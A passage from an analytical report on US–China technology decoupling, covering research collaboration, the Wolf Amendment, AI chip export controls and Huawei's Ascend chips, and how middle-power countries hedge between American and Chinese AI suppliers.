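Aghion and colleagues found that the European share of coauthors on Chinese papers kept rising after 2018, while the American share dropped sharply. If China's growth had caused that drop by making foreign partners unnecessary, collaboration with Europeans should have declined too. The pandemic doesn't easily explain the difference either, since China's closed borders kept out both Europeans and Americans. *Changes in co-publication patterns* also found a larger drop with the United States than with the European Union, starting in 2019. Jia and colleagues saw the first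 losses that year too.

*Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) cites Stanford University figures that joint American–Chinese AI publications grew by only 2.1% from 2020 to 2021, the slowest rate in a decade. It attributes the slowdown to political rivalry, but the pandemic probably contributed too, since borders were closed and conferences cancelled that year.

The American and Chinese AI research systems were already drifting apart when American policy turned against joint work, which makes recent policy look less decisive. In *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026) estimated how many AI papers each pair of countries would write together if partners matched at random, given each country's total number of international collaborations. The United States and China have fallen increasingly short of that number since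 the 2000s, a trend that began long before the China Initiative. They also cite each other less than the model predicts. The model cannot explain the drift.

American policy measurably harmed the scientists it affected, but it barely slowed Chinese science as a whole. Aghion and colleagues estimate that Chinese researchers would have published about 72,000 top-journal papers in 2021, instead of 60,000, if they had not lost collaborations. Their total output was only 4% lower than it would have been, and it kept rising. Jia and colleagues found that the fields the NIH investigations hurt most grew more slowly in both the United States and China.

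### The Wolf Amendment and China's space station

Space research provides a longer test, because Congress cut off most of NASA's cooperation with China in 2011 and China now has its own space station. The Wolf Amendment, named after Representative Frank Wolf, is a clause in the annual spending law that stops NASA from spending money on bilateral work with China unless Congress authorises it or NASA certifies, after consulting the FBI, that the work would not pass on sensitive technology. Wolf was concerned about espionage and China's human rights record.

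The amendment cannot have caused China's decision to build the station. In 1992, China's leaders approved a three-stage programme of crewed flights, a small laboratory and then a permanent station. They gave the station final approval in September 2010, seven months before the amendment became law. China launched its first orbiting laboratory in September 2011, five months after the amendment, so engineers must have built most of it beforehand.

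Earlier exclusion may have had more influence. The United States and its partners never admitted China to the International Space Station, although a Chinese vice-minister said in 2007 that his country hoped to join. The US government had also tightened controls on satellite exports in 1999, amid a congressional inquiry into Chinese acquisition of American technology. By 2010, Chinese planners had little reason to expect a place on anyone else's station. But the 1992 plan predated all of this, as well as the agreement to build the International Space Station.

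The amendment closed off an alternative. In 2009 Presidents Obama and Hu had agreed to start discussing joint human spaceflight, and NASA's administrator visited China the following year. If those talks had continued, China might still have built its station, since it wanted the prestige and the experience. But the two countries might also have flown astronauts on each other's spacecraft, and American scientists would have known more about a programme they now mostly watch from outside.

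NASA staff sometimes applied the Wolf Amendment more strictly than it required, much as NeurIPS later did with sanctions. In 2013 they barred Chinese scientists from an astronomy conference at a NASA centre in California. Several American astronomers announced a boycott, Wolf said the law did not require the ban, and NASA reversed it.

Narrow exceptions to the ban have worked. In 2021 NASA exchanged orbital data with China to keep their spacecraft around Mars from colliding. In 2023 it let NASA-funded researchers apply to study Moon rocks that a Chinese probe had brought back, and in 2025 China lent samples to institutions including two American universities. Congress has still renewed the general ban every year since 2011. Renewing it does little harm to American programmes because they have almost no joint projects with China left.

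## How denial creates substitutes, and how far two technology systems have separated

China had planned a space station long before the United States shut it out of joint projects, so the station is weak evidence that denial creates substitutes. AI chips are a better test, because Chinese companies were buying Nvidia's chips until American rules limited the supply. They now buy Huawei's too, although Huawei's newest AI chip does about half as much arithmetic per second as one Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

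### Why a buyer would pay more for a worse product

A company that chooses a worse domestic product is in effect buying insurance. Suppose that losing its foreign supplier would cost the company 100, mainly through delayed products and software it would have to rewrite. A domestic supplier charges 20 more for the same work, but no foreign government can stop its deliveries. The domestic product is worth buying if the expected loss exceeds the extra cost:

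chance of a cutoff × 100 > 20

Any chance above 20% is enough. Small yearly chances add up, as in the earlier rare-earth example, so a 5% chance each year is enough for a company keeping the same system for five years. If the domestic product would prevent only half of the loss, perhaps because supplies would run short in a crisis, the chance would have to exceed 40%.

The extra cost of using Huawei's chips depends on the kind of work. Epoch AI assumes prices of about $20,000 for Huawei's Ascend 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, a given amount of arithmetic costs about 3.4 times as much on Huawei's chip, but a given speed of reading from memory costs the same on both. Training a model takes a lot of arithmetic, while running one depends more on memory speed because the chip has to read the model's weights repeatedly as it generates an answer.

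Using domestic chips to guard against export controls is therefore harder for training models than for running them, which fits what Chinese companies do. According to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), leading developers such as DeepSeek still train largely on Nvidia's chips, then use more domestic chips to run the finished models.

By late November 2026, however, sellers in China were asking five to six times the American price for a B300 server, and Huawei had raised the price of the 950DT by 60%. If Epoch AI's $20,000 was the price before that increase, the same computation cost about 5.4 times as much on a 950DT as on a B300 at the American price (3.4 × 1.6). In China, the two would cost about the same on paper, even for training. Scarcity had removed most of the extra cost of choosing Huawei, even though its chips had not become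 better or cheaper.

### How a protected market helps the substitute improve

Manufacturers usually get better at making something the more of it they make. Suppose each doubling of a company's total output cuts its cost per chip by 20%. Three doublings leave about 51% of the original cost:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512

A domestic chip that starts at 120, against 100 for the foreign one, would cost 96 after one doubling and about 61 after three. If the foreign price stayed at 100, customers who had bought the domestic chip as insurance would soon prefer it for its price. They would then have no reason to return to the foreign chip when the threat of a cutoff ended.

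The difficulty is selling enough chips at 120 to reach the first doubling. A government can help by keeping foreign products out, and foreign export controls can have the same effect. Until late 2025, the best Nvidia chip that Washington allowed in China was the H20. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations calculates in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that the H200, which was approved later, has more than six times the H20's processing power. He also cites a finding by DeepSeek's researchers that Huawei's Ascend 910C performs 60% as well as Nvidia's H100, which is similar to the H200 apart from its slower memory. On those figures, the 910C had over three times the processing power of the H20. The chip Nvidia could legally sell in competition with Huawei in China was therefore far worse than Nvidia's best.

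American rules can reduce that protection as well as create it. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a recent policy change could shrink the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times.

Chinese suppliers have gained customers quickly. In 2025 they supplied 1.65 million of the 4 million AI chips sold in China, or 41%, according to figures from the research firm IDC in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%*. Nvidia's share was 55%, down from the 95% it says it had before the controls. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* reports that Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026. By October 2026 its chief, Eric Xu, was saying Ascend chips had overtaken Nvidia's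 in China, according to ServerNews' *Huawei Chief* (2026). This is the company's own claim, and Beijing had helped by discouraging purchases from Nvidia.

More sales do not guarantee more learning, though. A company learns from the work it does itself, and the 910C, like the earlier 910B, relied on foreign components. Huawei gained experience in designing and selling chips, but factories in Taiwan and South Korea gained much of the manufacturing experience. The 60% price rise also conflicts with the learning calculation. Huawei attributed the rise to a component shortage, and a company that is short of parts cannot keep doubling its output.

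Nvidia's chips are improving too, and the company says its new Rubin generation delivers 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt as the previous one. If foreign chips improve faster than domestic ones, the extra cost of using domestic chips as insurance can grow even while the domestic chips get cheaper.

### The refusal of Intel's chips in 2015

The United States had already refused processors to China once, long enough ago to see what followed. In 2013 China's Tianhe-2 became the world's fastest supercomputer, using Intel processors and Intel accelerators, which are extra chips for heavy calculation. According to The Register (2015), the Commerce Department told Intel in August 2014 that it needed an export licence to supply certain Chinese supercomputer projects. Intel applied and the department refused. In February 2015 the department put four institutions connected with Tianhe-2 on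 the Entity List, citing "nuclear explosive activities".

China replied with its own restriction. Sovereign Data (2015), a research briefing, reports that from 15 August 2015 Chinese companies needed licences to export supercomputing hardware. The government cited national security and the need to protect domestic high-tech industry. The exchange resembles those over chips and minerals since 2022, although China had much less to withhold in 2015.

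The machine's developer, the National University of Defense Technology, then designed its own accelerator, the Matrix-2000. The computer scientist Jack Dongarra estimated that this took about two years and that the chip roughly matched Intel's product at the time (HPCwire, 2017). The university had hoped to install it by 2016, but in September 2017 the upgrade was only a quarter complete. The upgrade roughly doubled the machine's theoretical speed. Engineers replaced the accelerators they could no longer buy but kept the machine's 35,584 Intel processors.

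Another Chinese machine, Sunway TaihuLight, took first place in June 2016 using only Chinese processors. Feldman (2016), in *China Tops Supercomputer Rankings with New 93-Petaflop Machine*, thinks the American refusal probably did not affect TaihuLight's timing. The machine was already due to receive Chinese processors, and a predecessor had used an earlier version in 2011. But Feldman credits the refusal with prompting a more concerted national effort to make such chips. The refusal probably also delayed Tianhe-2, which might otherwise have reached about 100 petaflops (100 quadrillion calculations a second) well before TaihuLight.

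The refusal therefore delayed one machine by a year or more and strengthened a programme that already existed. In the 2016 presentation *International HPC Activities*, Dongarra summed up the new Chinese attitude as "Anything but from the US". China now planned to build a computer ten times as fast without American chips.

Dongarra's slides also show how much work it can take to adapt software to an incompatible system. Existing programs would run on TaihuLight without changes, but slowly, because they used only a few of each processor's cores. To use the rest, ten people rewrote a climate model, which grew from 20,000 lines of code to 100,000.

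A decade later, China again has the fastest machine on the TOP500 list, LineShine. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) gives its speed as 2.198 exaflops, or 2.198 quintillion calculations a second. That is about 21% faster than the best American machine. Weng (2026), in *China's All-CPU Supercomputer LineShine Keeps Its World No. 1 Ranking*, says LineShine's builders used a Chinese processor and no accelerators because American controls kept them from getting American ones.

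This success is weaker evidence of progress in AI than it seems, because the ranking tests calculations on 64-bit numbers, whereas AI chips mostly use numbers of 4 to 16 bits. Weng also notes that much of the world's new hardware goes into companies' AI data centres rather than traditional supercomputers. China has shown that it can build one outstanding machine without American chips, but AI companies need millions of chips a year.

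### What Huawei and its suppliers can make

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also about seven times as powerful on average. Measured by the number of H100s that would do the same arithmetic, Huawei's output equals 880,000 and Nvidia's 23 million:

880,000 / 23,000,000 ≈ 3.8%

McGuire had reached a similar result in December 2025. Assuming that Huawei made 800,000 chips that year, McGuire estimated its output of computing power at about 5% of Nvidia's, falling to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. With half as many chips, the figure would start below 3% and fall to 1%. The higher scenario was meant to be generous to Huawei, but Epoch AI later used 800,000 as its central estimate for 2025. Huawei seems to have made more chips than most analysts expected without getting much closer to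 Nvidia.

McGuire uses these figures to argue for keeping the export controls. Nvidia, which wants to sell in China, argues against them. A spokesperson told The Wire China that China's ability to produce competitive AI systems was "a fact", pointing to leading Chinese models that run well on domestic hardware. McGuire and Nvidia are partly talking about different goals. A country needs close to its rival's total computing power to compete at training the strongest model, but much less to keep its own services running after a cutoff. Huawei is far from the first goal and closer to the second, though it still cannot meet Chinese demand.

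Manufacturing is one obstacle. Huawei depends on SMIC, which cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold advantage through 2030.

SMIC's limits also affect the size of Huawei's chips. Each 910C contained two dies of about 665 square millimetres, many of them reportedly made by TSMC. For the Ascend 950, which relies much more on SMIC, Huawei shrank the dies to about 400 square millimetres. A larger die is more likely to contain a flaw. Epoch AI assumes that 70% of phone chips measuring 137 square millimetres work. At the same density of flaws, about 18% of the larger Ascend dies would be usable, compared with 35% of the smaller ones. Smaller dies give Huawei more working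 chips, but replacing a foreign manufacturer still reduced performance. McGuire points out that, according to Huawei's own published plans, the 950 has less processing power than the 910C.

Memory is an even tighter limit in 2026. Epoch AI expects Chinese companies to use up the last of their stockpiled foreign high-bandwidth memory this year. Its estimate of Huawei's production shows how much still depends on foreign supplies:

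| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, cheaper memory that Chinese companies can make |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign high-bandwidth memory, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled foreign high-bandwidth memory |

About a third of the chips use foreign memory, and only 16% use fast Chinese memory. The figure for smuggling is speculative, because Epoch AI inferred it from unusual rises in two distributors' revenue. Demand already far exceeds supply. DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, half of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

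By one industry estimate, CXMT, China's largest memory maker, will begin processing 100,000 wafers a month for high-bandwidth memory in 2028, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025. Even so, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output would be only about 1% of Nvidia's in 2028 if it relied entirely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory. By then, the weakness of Huawei's processors would matter almost as much as the shortage of memory.

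Huawei has responded by designing around what it cannot buy. It designed the 950PR chip for the stage of running a model where slow memory matters least. It is also linking more chips together in a system due in late 2026, which connects up to 8,192, whereas Nvidia's standard rack connects 72. Huawei also plans to stack one layer of circuits on another, which would fit more transistors into the same area without better lithography. It does not expect to use this technique in its AI chips until 2030, two years after Nvidia plans to use a similar one with denser layers.

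In September 2026 Huawei moved up the launch of its next training chip, the Ascend 960DT, by three quarters to early 2027 (Open Systems, *Huawei Speeds Up Release of Powerful AI Chips*, 2026). Epoch AI's forecast does not include this change. But an earlier launch does not produce more memory, and Huawei has admitted that supply could not keep up with demand (Peddie, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, 2026).

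### Tools that China can still buy

Chinese buyers of chipmaking tools have kept using foreign suppliers where they can, which suggests that denial matters. Stacking circuits requires machines that align and join thin layers of silicon, and American controls do not cover most of them. The Dutch company Besi is the leading maker of one type. China's share of its revenue rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the last quarter. Huawei chose stacking partly to escape one foreign dependence, but the technique is creating a new dependence on foreign machines.

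Chinese companies are preparing in case these sales end too. The toolmaker Naura introduced its own bonding machine in March 2026, although its customers could still buy foreign ones. If the insurance argument is right, factories will use the better foreign machines while they can and help domestic suppliers get ready to replace them. A new control on bonding tools would then hurt China now but might achieve little in a few years.

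Lithography machines are much harder to replace. The controls have given China a strong incentive to build its own, but Epoch AI does not expect Chinese versions of the most advanced type until after 2030. How soon denial leads to a substitute depends on how hard the technology is to make.

### Huawei's software and Nvidia's

Huawei's alternative to CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, is CANN, which dates from 2018. CANN is much less mature than CUDA, so Huawei's Ascend chips spend more of their time waiting for data or instructions. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia chips.

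Software improves with use, much as manufacturing does. Demanding customers find faults, the supplier fixes them, and the better software attracts more customers. Nvidia has benefited from this for years. Export controls give CANN a similar opportunity, because Chinese developers who cannot get enough Nvidia chips have to make Ascend chips work. Epoch AI thinks this process has started but that CANN remains years behind.

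Huawei is also making its system more like Nvidia's. Earlier Ascend chips used a programming style that did not suit code written for Nvidia, but the 950 adds hardware for the style CUDA uses. Huawei has also published much of CANN's code and is connecting it to PyTorch, a widely used toolkit that lets developers describe a model without writing separate instructions for each chip. This compatibility makes it easier for developers to move programs from Nvidia to Huawei, and also to move them back.

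### Whether controls pushed developers towards open models

Developers who are short of chips may also turn to open-weight models, which they can adapt to whatever hardware they have. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) looks for this response by combining Chinese policy documents, a list of model releases, activity on the code-sharing site GitHub, research papers, their authors' company affiliations, and US patents.

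Their main test counts forks, the copies developers make of a project to use or change it. They studied the five weeks around each of four American policy events: the CHIPS and Science Act of 9 August 2022, which subsidised American chipmaking, and the export controls of 7 October 2022, 17 October 2023 and 2 December 2024.

Around these events, every 100 projects related to large language models gained an average of 14.3 extra forks, or copies, a week from developers whom Jin and colleagues associate with China, compared with 1.2 from those they associate with the United States. The gap was widest around the controls that directly limited computing power. Jin and colleagues also tracked projects unrelated to language models, to separate a response to the controls from general changes in Chinese and American programmers' activity.

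A serious weakness of the study is that Jin and colleagues did not know where the developers were and used the time of day instead. They counted a fork as Chinese if it happened in hours 0 to 17 and as American if it happened later. GitHub records universal time, so the "Chinese" hours include the whole European working day and the morning in New York. They also make up three quarters of the day, so if forks had risen evenly around the clock, the Chinese group would have gained three times as many as the American one. The actual ratio was about 12 to 1, which the longer period cannot fully explain, but developers in Europe or India could account for some of the difference.

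Other events also coincided with the controls. Jin and colleagues measured changes from the week before each event. In October 2022 that week was China's National Day holiday, so Chinese activity would probably have risen afterwards anyway. DeepSeek released its V3 model on 26 December 2024, less than four weeks after that month's controls, and a popular new model gives developers another reason to copy related projects. The comparison with unrelated projects should remove much of the holiday's effect, but not the effect of a new language model. Jin and colleagues therefore report an association between the controls and the forks, but do not claim to have proved that the controls caused them.

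They also found that after October 2022 Chinese researchers published more papers than Americans on ways to use less computing power, such as compressing models, and that their lead grew, as one would expect if chips were scarce. But this lead is a difference in the number of papers, so it would also grow if Chinese researchers were publishing more on every subject, as they were.

The evidence on who uses which models is stronger, and it counts against separation. Researchers in the United States and China mention Chinese open-weight models in their papers at broadly similar rates. Company researchers in each country somewhat prefer domestic models but use models from both countries. Chinese developers have also widely adopted American open-weight models.

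American patents, by contrast, often mention American models such as LLaMA, ChatGPT and Claude, but almost never Qwen or DeepSeek. Jin and colleagues suspect that patents understate the use of Chinese models because company lawyers prefer not to disclose it. Publication delays may also contribute, since US patent applications normally stay secret for 18 months and the best-known Chinese models are recent. The scarcity of mentions is therefore weak evidence that American companies avoid these models.

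Evidence on substitution goes beyond AI models. Jin and colleagues cite a 2024 *Management Science* study by the economists Han, Jiang and Mei as showing that American restrictions appear to have spurred domestic substitution and greater self-reliance in China. Sastry, Heim and colleagues had warned in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that chip controls would strengthen the incentive to build a supply chain free of American involvement. They added that two separate supply chains would leave each country with less influence over the other's AI.

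### How separate each layer is

Two countries can buy from different suppliers and still have compatible systems. Systems are incompatible when work done for one has to be redone for the other, as with the climate model on TaihuLight. The difference matters for the claimed cycle because Chinese customers who had only changed suppliers could return to American products once they trusted the supply again, but if the systems were incompatible, they would also have to pay for a second conversion.

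The ratings below are judgements based on the evidence above. They describe China's position in late 2026.

| Layer | Different suppliers? | Incompatible systems? |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking tools | Partly: China still imports most of its tools but cannot buy the most advanced | Slightly |
| Manufacturing of AI chips | Almost entirely, now that TSMC may not make them for Huawei | Moderately: engineers have to adapt a design to each factory's process |
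| High-bandwidth memory | Increasingly, as foreign stockpiles run out | Slightly |
| AI chips and their networks | Mostly for running models, much less for training | Substantially |
| Programming software | Partly: Chinese developers use both CUDA and CANN | Substantially, but less than before |
| Models | Partly: American companies bar Chinese users from some closed models | Slightly |

Separation has gone furthest in the middle of the stack, where American controls are strictest. China's chip industry seems separate but still relies on foreign machines, because the country's tool industry is far from independent. Chinese companies may design and manufacture an AI chip but still depend on Dutch or Japanese equipment that the manufacturer could not replace this decade.

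Supercomputing suggests that separate suppliers do not always make systems less compatible over time. TaihuLight's Chinese processors had their own instruction set, the basic commands that all its software had to use. LineShine's designers used a Chinese processor instead of an American supplier's, but Weng reports that it uses the Arm architecture, which processors in many other countries share.

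Models are the least separate layer of the two systems. A developer can train a model on Nvidia's chips and run it on Huawei's, as DeepSeek does, and an American company can download the same weights and run them on Nvidia chips. China's draft export controls would not make its models harder to run on foreign chips.

The software that connects models to chips could still change this. Chinese developers could return to Nvidia without rewriting much if they write most of their programs in PyTorch, but returning will get harder each year if they tune their models closely to Ascend chips to get the most out of scarce hardware. Epoch AI expects the shortage to encourage such tuning, while Huawei's efforts to support PyTorch and imitate CUDA make it easier to move code between the two systems.

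## Why other countries hedge between the two suppliers

China can replace some foreign chips because it has a large chip industry. Most countries have no such industry and no company that trains leading models, so they must buy from America, China or both. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) calls a place an "AI middle power" if it hosts no leading developer but has enough market or regulatory weight to affect how companies deploy models there. These countries' choices will help determine whether the American and Chinese technology systems grow into blocs.

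### Power at the centre of a network

In May 2018 the United States withdrew from the nuclear agreement with Iran and restored its sanctions. Many of the penalties fell on foreign companies, including some with no presence in America. Those companies took the threat seriously largely because they needed a financial network centred on the United States.

Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, explain how a state gains this kind of power. Large networks tend to grow unevenly, so a few hubs have far more connections than the rest. Liberal scholars had instead expected global networks to spread power around, since everyone in them depends on everyone else. A government with authority over a hub can cut others off, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect, and watch what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect.

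The government also needs laws and institutions that let it give orders to whoever runs the hub. In bank messaging, the United States and its allies could both monitor other countries and exclude them, as long as the allies agreed among themselves. On the internet, Washington could collect information without its allies' consent, but it lacked the domestic institutions to require companies to cut other countries off.

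Hosted AI models are a new hub of this kind. A few American companies receive requests from all over the world on their servers and can read them. The June 2026 order to Anthropic tested whether Washington could also shut foreign customers out. They lost access, although the order's legal basis is still in dispute. The November 2026 chip rule restricts who may use American chips abroad and also gathers information, since some exemptions depend on suppliers' reports. A customer who already has a model's weights and the chips to run them can't be monitored or cut off in these ways.

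### Why protection can be sensible for one country and wasteful for all

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, built a mathematical model of how countries defend themselves against such power. It has one dominant state, the hegemon, and events happen in three stages:

1. Every government sets policies for its own companies, such as a subsidy for a domestic service or a tax on a foreign one.
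2. The hegemon makes demands of foreign companies and threatens to cut off those that refuse. It may want money, political concessions or a change in what they buy.
3. Companies accept or refuse, and then produce with whatever they can still get.

Governments cannot change their policies after the first stage, because a country that loses its supplier has no time to build an industry. A company accepts the hegemon's demands if complying leaves it at least as well off as losing the hegemon's product would. The hegemon's power is therefore the difference between what the company earns with the product and what it would earn without it.

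Suppose a company earns 100 with American AI and 50 with the best alternative. The United States can demand up to 50 for access, and if it demands the full 50, the company is left with 50 whether it accepts or not. If the American product improves, the United States can demand more, so the company's own government can help it only by improving the alternative.

Economies of scale make this worse. Clayton and colleagues' main example is financial services, where each new user in any country makes the dominant system more useful to its other users, while a national system improves only with use at home. AI is similar in some ways, because a large customer base spreads the cost of training a model and developers write software for the chips most people use. Relying on one big supplier is efficient, but it leaves every country's own alternative small and weak.

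In an invented example, ten countries use a hegemon's AI service that is worth 10 to each of them for every country using it, or 100 when all ten do. A country that relied only on its own alternative would get 60, but while its companies use the hegemon's service, the alternative has few customers and is worth only 50. The hegemon can therefore demand 50 from each country and leave it with 50. Since each would get 60 by leaving, all ten leave. They end up with 60 each instead of 100, and the hegemon collects nothing.

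The hegemon would do better to commit in advance to a limit on what it takes. If it could promise to take no more than a fifth of the service's value, each country would keep 80 and stay, and the hegemon would collect 200 in total. Clayton and colleagues prove that a strict enough limit benefits both sides in their basic model. They interpret bodies such as the World Trade Organization partly as such promises, which powerful states make because restraint keeps other countries dependent on them.

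Even then, departures can spread, a process known in the model as a "fragmentation doom loop". If three of the ten countries leave for reasons of their own, the service is worth only 70 to the other seven, who would keep 56 after the hegemon's share. That is less than 60, so they leave too. If only two had left, the other eight would have kept 64 and stayed.

The complete break in the example is an extreme case, and in the general model countries move only partly away from the hegemon. Clayton and colleagues also find that a government does best to leave its companies alone unless one company's choices affect others through economies of scale or prices. The argument therefore supports protecting a few industries, not everything a country imports. A larger limit for AI is that the model has only one hegemon, so it cannot show what happens when a second one competes for the same customers.

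### Why the last few per cent of control matter most

Clayton and colleagues also derive a formula for how power grows with market share. If the hegemon withholds its part of a country's foreign supply of something, the price of that supply in effect rises by this factor:

price factor = (1 / (1 − *ω*))^(1 / (*σ* − 1))

Here *ω* is the share of the foreign supply that the hegemon controls, and *σ* measures how easily buyers can replace one supplier's product with another's. A low *σ* means poor substitutes. Clayton and colleagues assume a value of 6 for goods and most services and 1.78 for financial services, which gives:

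| Share the hegemon controls | Goods and most services | Financial services |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.1 times | 2.4 times |
| 80% | 1.4 times | 7.9 times |
| 90% | 1.6 times | 19 times |
| 99% | 2.5 times | 366 times |

The damage to a whole economy is much smaller than these factors suggest, since a country can also turn to domestic suppliers and may spend little on the product. But a country can still escape much of the pressure by buying modestly from a second supplier. If the hegemon's share of a country's imported financial services falls from 90% to 80%, the price effect shrinks by more than half.

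The second supplier does not gain all the power that the hegemon loses in this way. A country that buys 90% of its financial services from America and its allies and 10% from China can resist much American pressure without becoming vulnerable to China. An earlier version of the paper, *A theory of economic coercion and fragmentation* (2024), gives real examples of such fallbacks. Russia built its own bank messaging system after the 2014 sanctions, which may have reduced the harm when some of its banks later lost access to the main international one. China is developing a system that other countries can join. Both are still inefficient substitutes.

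Clayton and colleagues do not estimate *σ* for AI chips, but it is probably low, given Nvidia's hold on the software used to program them. If *σ* were 2, cutting the hegemon's share from 95% to 85% would reduce the price factor from 20 to about 7.

The formula assumes, however, that the buyer is too small to affect other suppliers' prices, which is false if many countries turn to the same fallback at once. Huawei cannot meet demand even in China, so its chips would be a poor fallback for the rest of the world. Open-weight models fit the formula better because downloading a model doesn't reduce the supply for others, though users still need chips to run it.

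### What Washington and Beijing offer

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 divided the world into three tiers. The United States and 18 allies could buy advanced AI chips with few limits, while China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo could buy almost none. Every other country was in the middle tier and had a cap of 790 million units of total processing performance for the three years to 2027:

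790,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 49,900 H100 chips

The same cap would have allowed only about 22,000 of the newer B200 chips. A government could, however, double its cap by signing a security agreement with Washington, and orders of up to about 1,700 H100s did not count towards it. Companies that passed a security review could buy far more. But the largest American cloud companies could get a general authorisation only if they kept at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country.

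The middle tier included India, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland, the United Arab Emirates and 17 of the European Union's 27 members. When the Commerce Department abandoned the rule in May 2025, it said second-tier status would have damaged relations with dozens of countries. By the logic of Clayton and colleagues' model, the caps would also have reduced American power, because a country that can buy less has less to lose from a cutoff.

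Two months later President Trump ordered nearly the opposite. The American AI Exports Program invites groups of companies to offer foreign buyers complete AI systems, from chips and data centres to models, security and applications, with government help on financing. A good package gives buyers more reason to stay with American suppliers, but it also means they could lose the whole system at once. The offer is therefore attractive only to governments that trust Washington not to cut them off. The shutdown of Anthropic's models came less than a year after Trump's order.

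China's offer starts with free models that anyone can download. Clayton and colleagues describe how a hegemon might sell its exports cheaply to discourage other countries from developing alternatives and make them dependent. Free models could have that effect on foreign developers. But China can withhold only future versions, since it cannot take back weights that companies have already downloaded.

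Beijing has also founded the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, under an agreement that representatives of 29 countries signed on 16 July 2026. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. Xi Jinping presented the organization at a conference as an answer to the wishes of the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the same conference that every nation needed a seat at the table.

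So far the material benefits are modest. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years, or 1,000 a year between all of them. The founding agreement aims to make AI beneficial, safe and fair, but these goals don't limit China's power to cut other countries off. In Clayton and colleagues' model, a hegemon benefits from promising such limits. China could make the organisation more valuable to its members by limiting its own power to restrict exports of models or minerals.

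### How Europe, the Gulf and Southeast Asia have responded

Within two days of the Anthropic shutdown, the European Commission said that American controls "should not be discriminatory" (Euronews, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). A spokesperson also called the episode another example of why Europe had to strengthen its technological sovereignty (News.at, *EU-Kommission prüft Folgen von KI-Beschränkung für Anthropic*, 2026).

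Austria, one of the EU members in the old middle tier, went further and wrote to the Commission asking it to explore hosting Anthropic inside the EU, according to The News International's *Austria lobbies EU to host Anthropic; Seeking AI sovereignty* (2026). That might bring the servers to Europe, but American export rules would still apply to American technology there.

The more common plan is "sovereign AI", which means national control of chips, data centres or models. The EU announced in February 2025 that it would raise €20 billion for several "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced AI chips. Most of those chips would probably come from Nvidia. Chips keep working after a ban, so Europe would be safer from another sudden shutdown, but it would still need American approval to replace the chips.

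Woodward and Rogoyski think that most countries can control where they run models and what happens to their data, but cannot train models that keep up with the leaders'. The cost of training a leading model grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. If a leading model costs $1 billion to train today, matching the leaders in three years would cost between $8 billion and $43 billion. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend a mix of measures instead, including negotiated guarantees of access, shared regional projects and open-weight models. In August 2026, two months before China published its draft controls, they warned that the open-weight option was more politically vulnerable than people commonly assumed.

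Gulf governments have more money than most and have used it to secure American chips. G42, the leading AI company in the United Arab Emirates, agreed to remove Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in April 2024. In the model, too, a hegemon may ask a customer to use less of the alternative as a condition of access. In November 2025 Washington approved sales of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each to G42 and Humain, a Saudi state company.

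Yet the Emirates kept using some Chinese technology. In September 2025, a university in Abu Dhabi and G42 released K2 Think, a reasoning model that they had built on Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and ran on chips from the American company Cerebras.

Southeast Asian countries have tried similar combinations. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI system that would use 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips, then withdrew the statement within about a day, after it drew attention in Washington. That November, Singapore's national AI programme chose Qwen instead of Meta's Llama as the basis for a new regional language model, and met less resistance.

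The November 2026 rule affects Southeast Asia more directly than the June shutdown did. It requires new import licences that American companies operating in the region can avoid, so local customers have a reason to rent from an American company instead of building their own data centres. That makes them more dependent on the hub and gives their governments a reason to want a Chinese alternative. By 5 December the rule had been in force for only 16 days, too short a time to change what these countries buy.

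### GPS, Galileo and BeiDou

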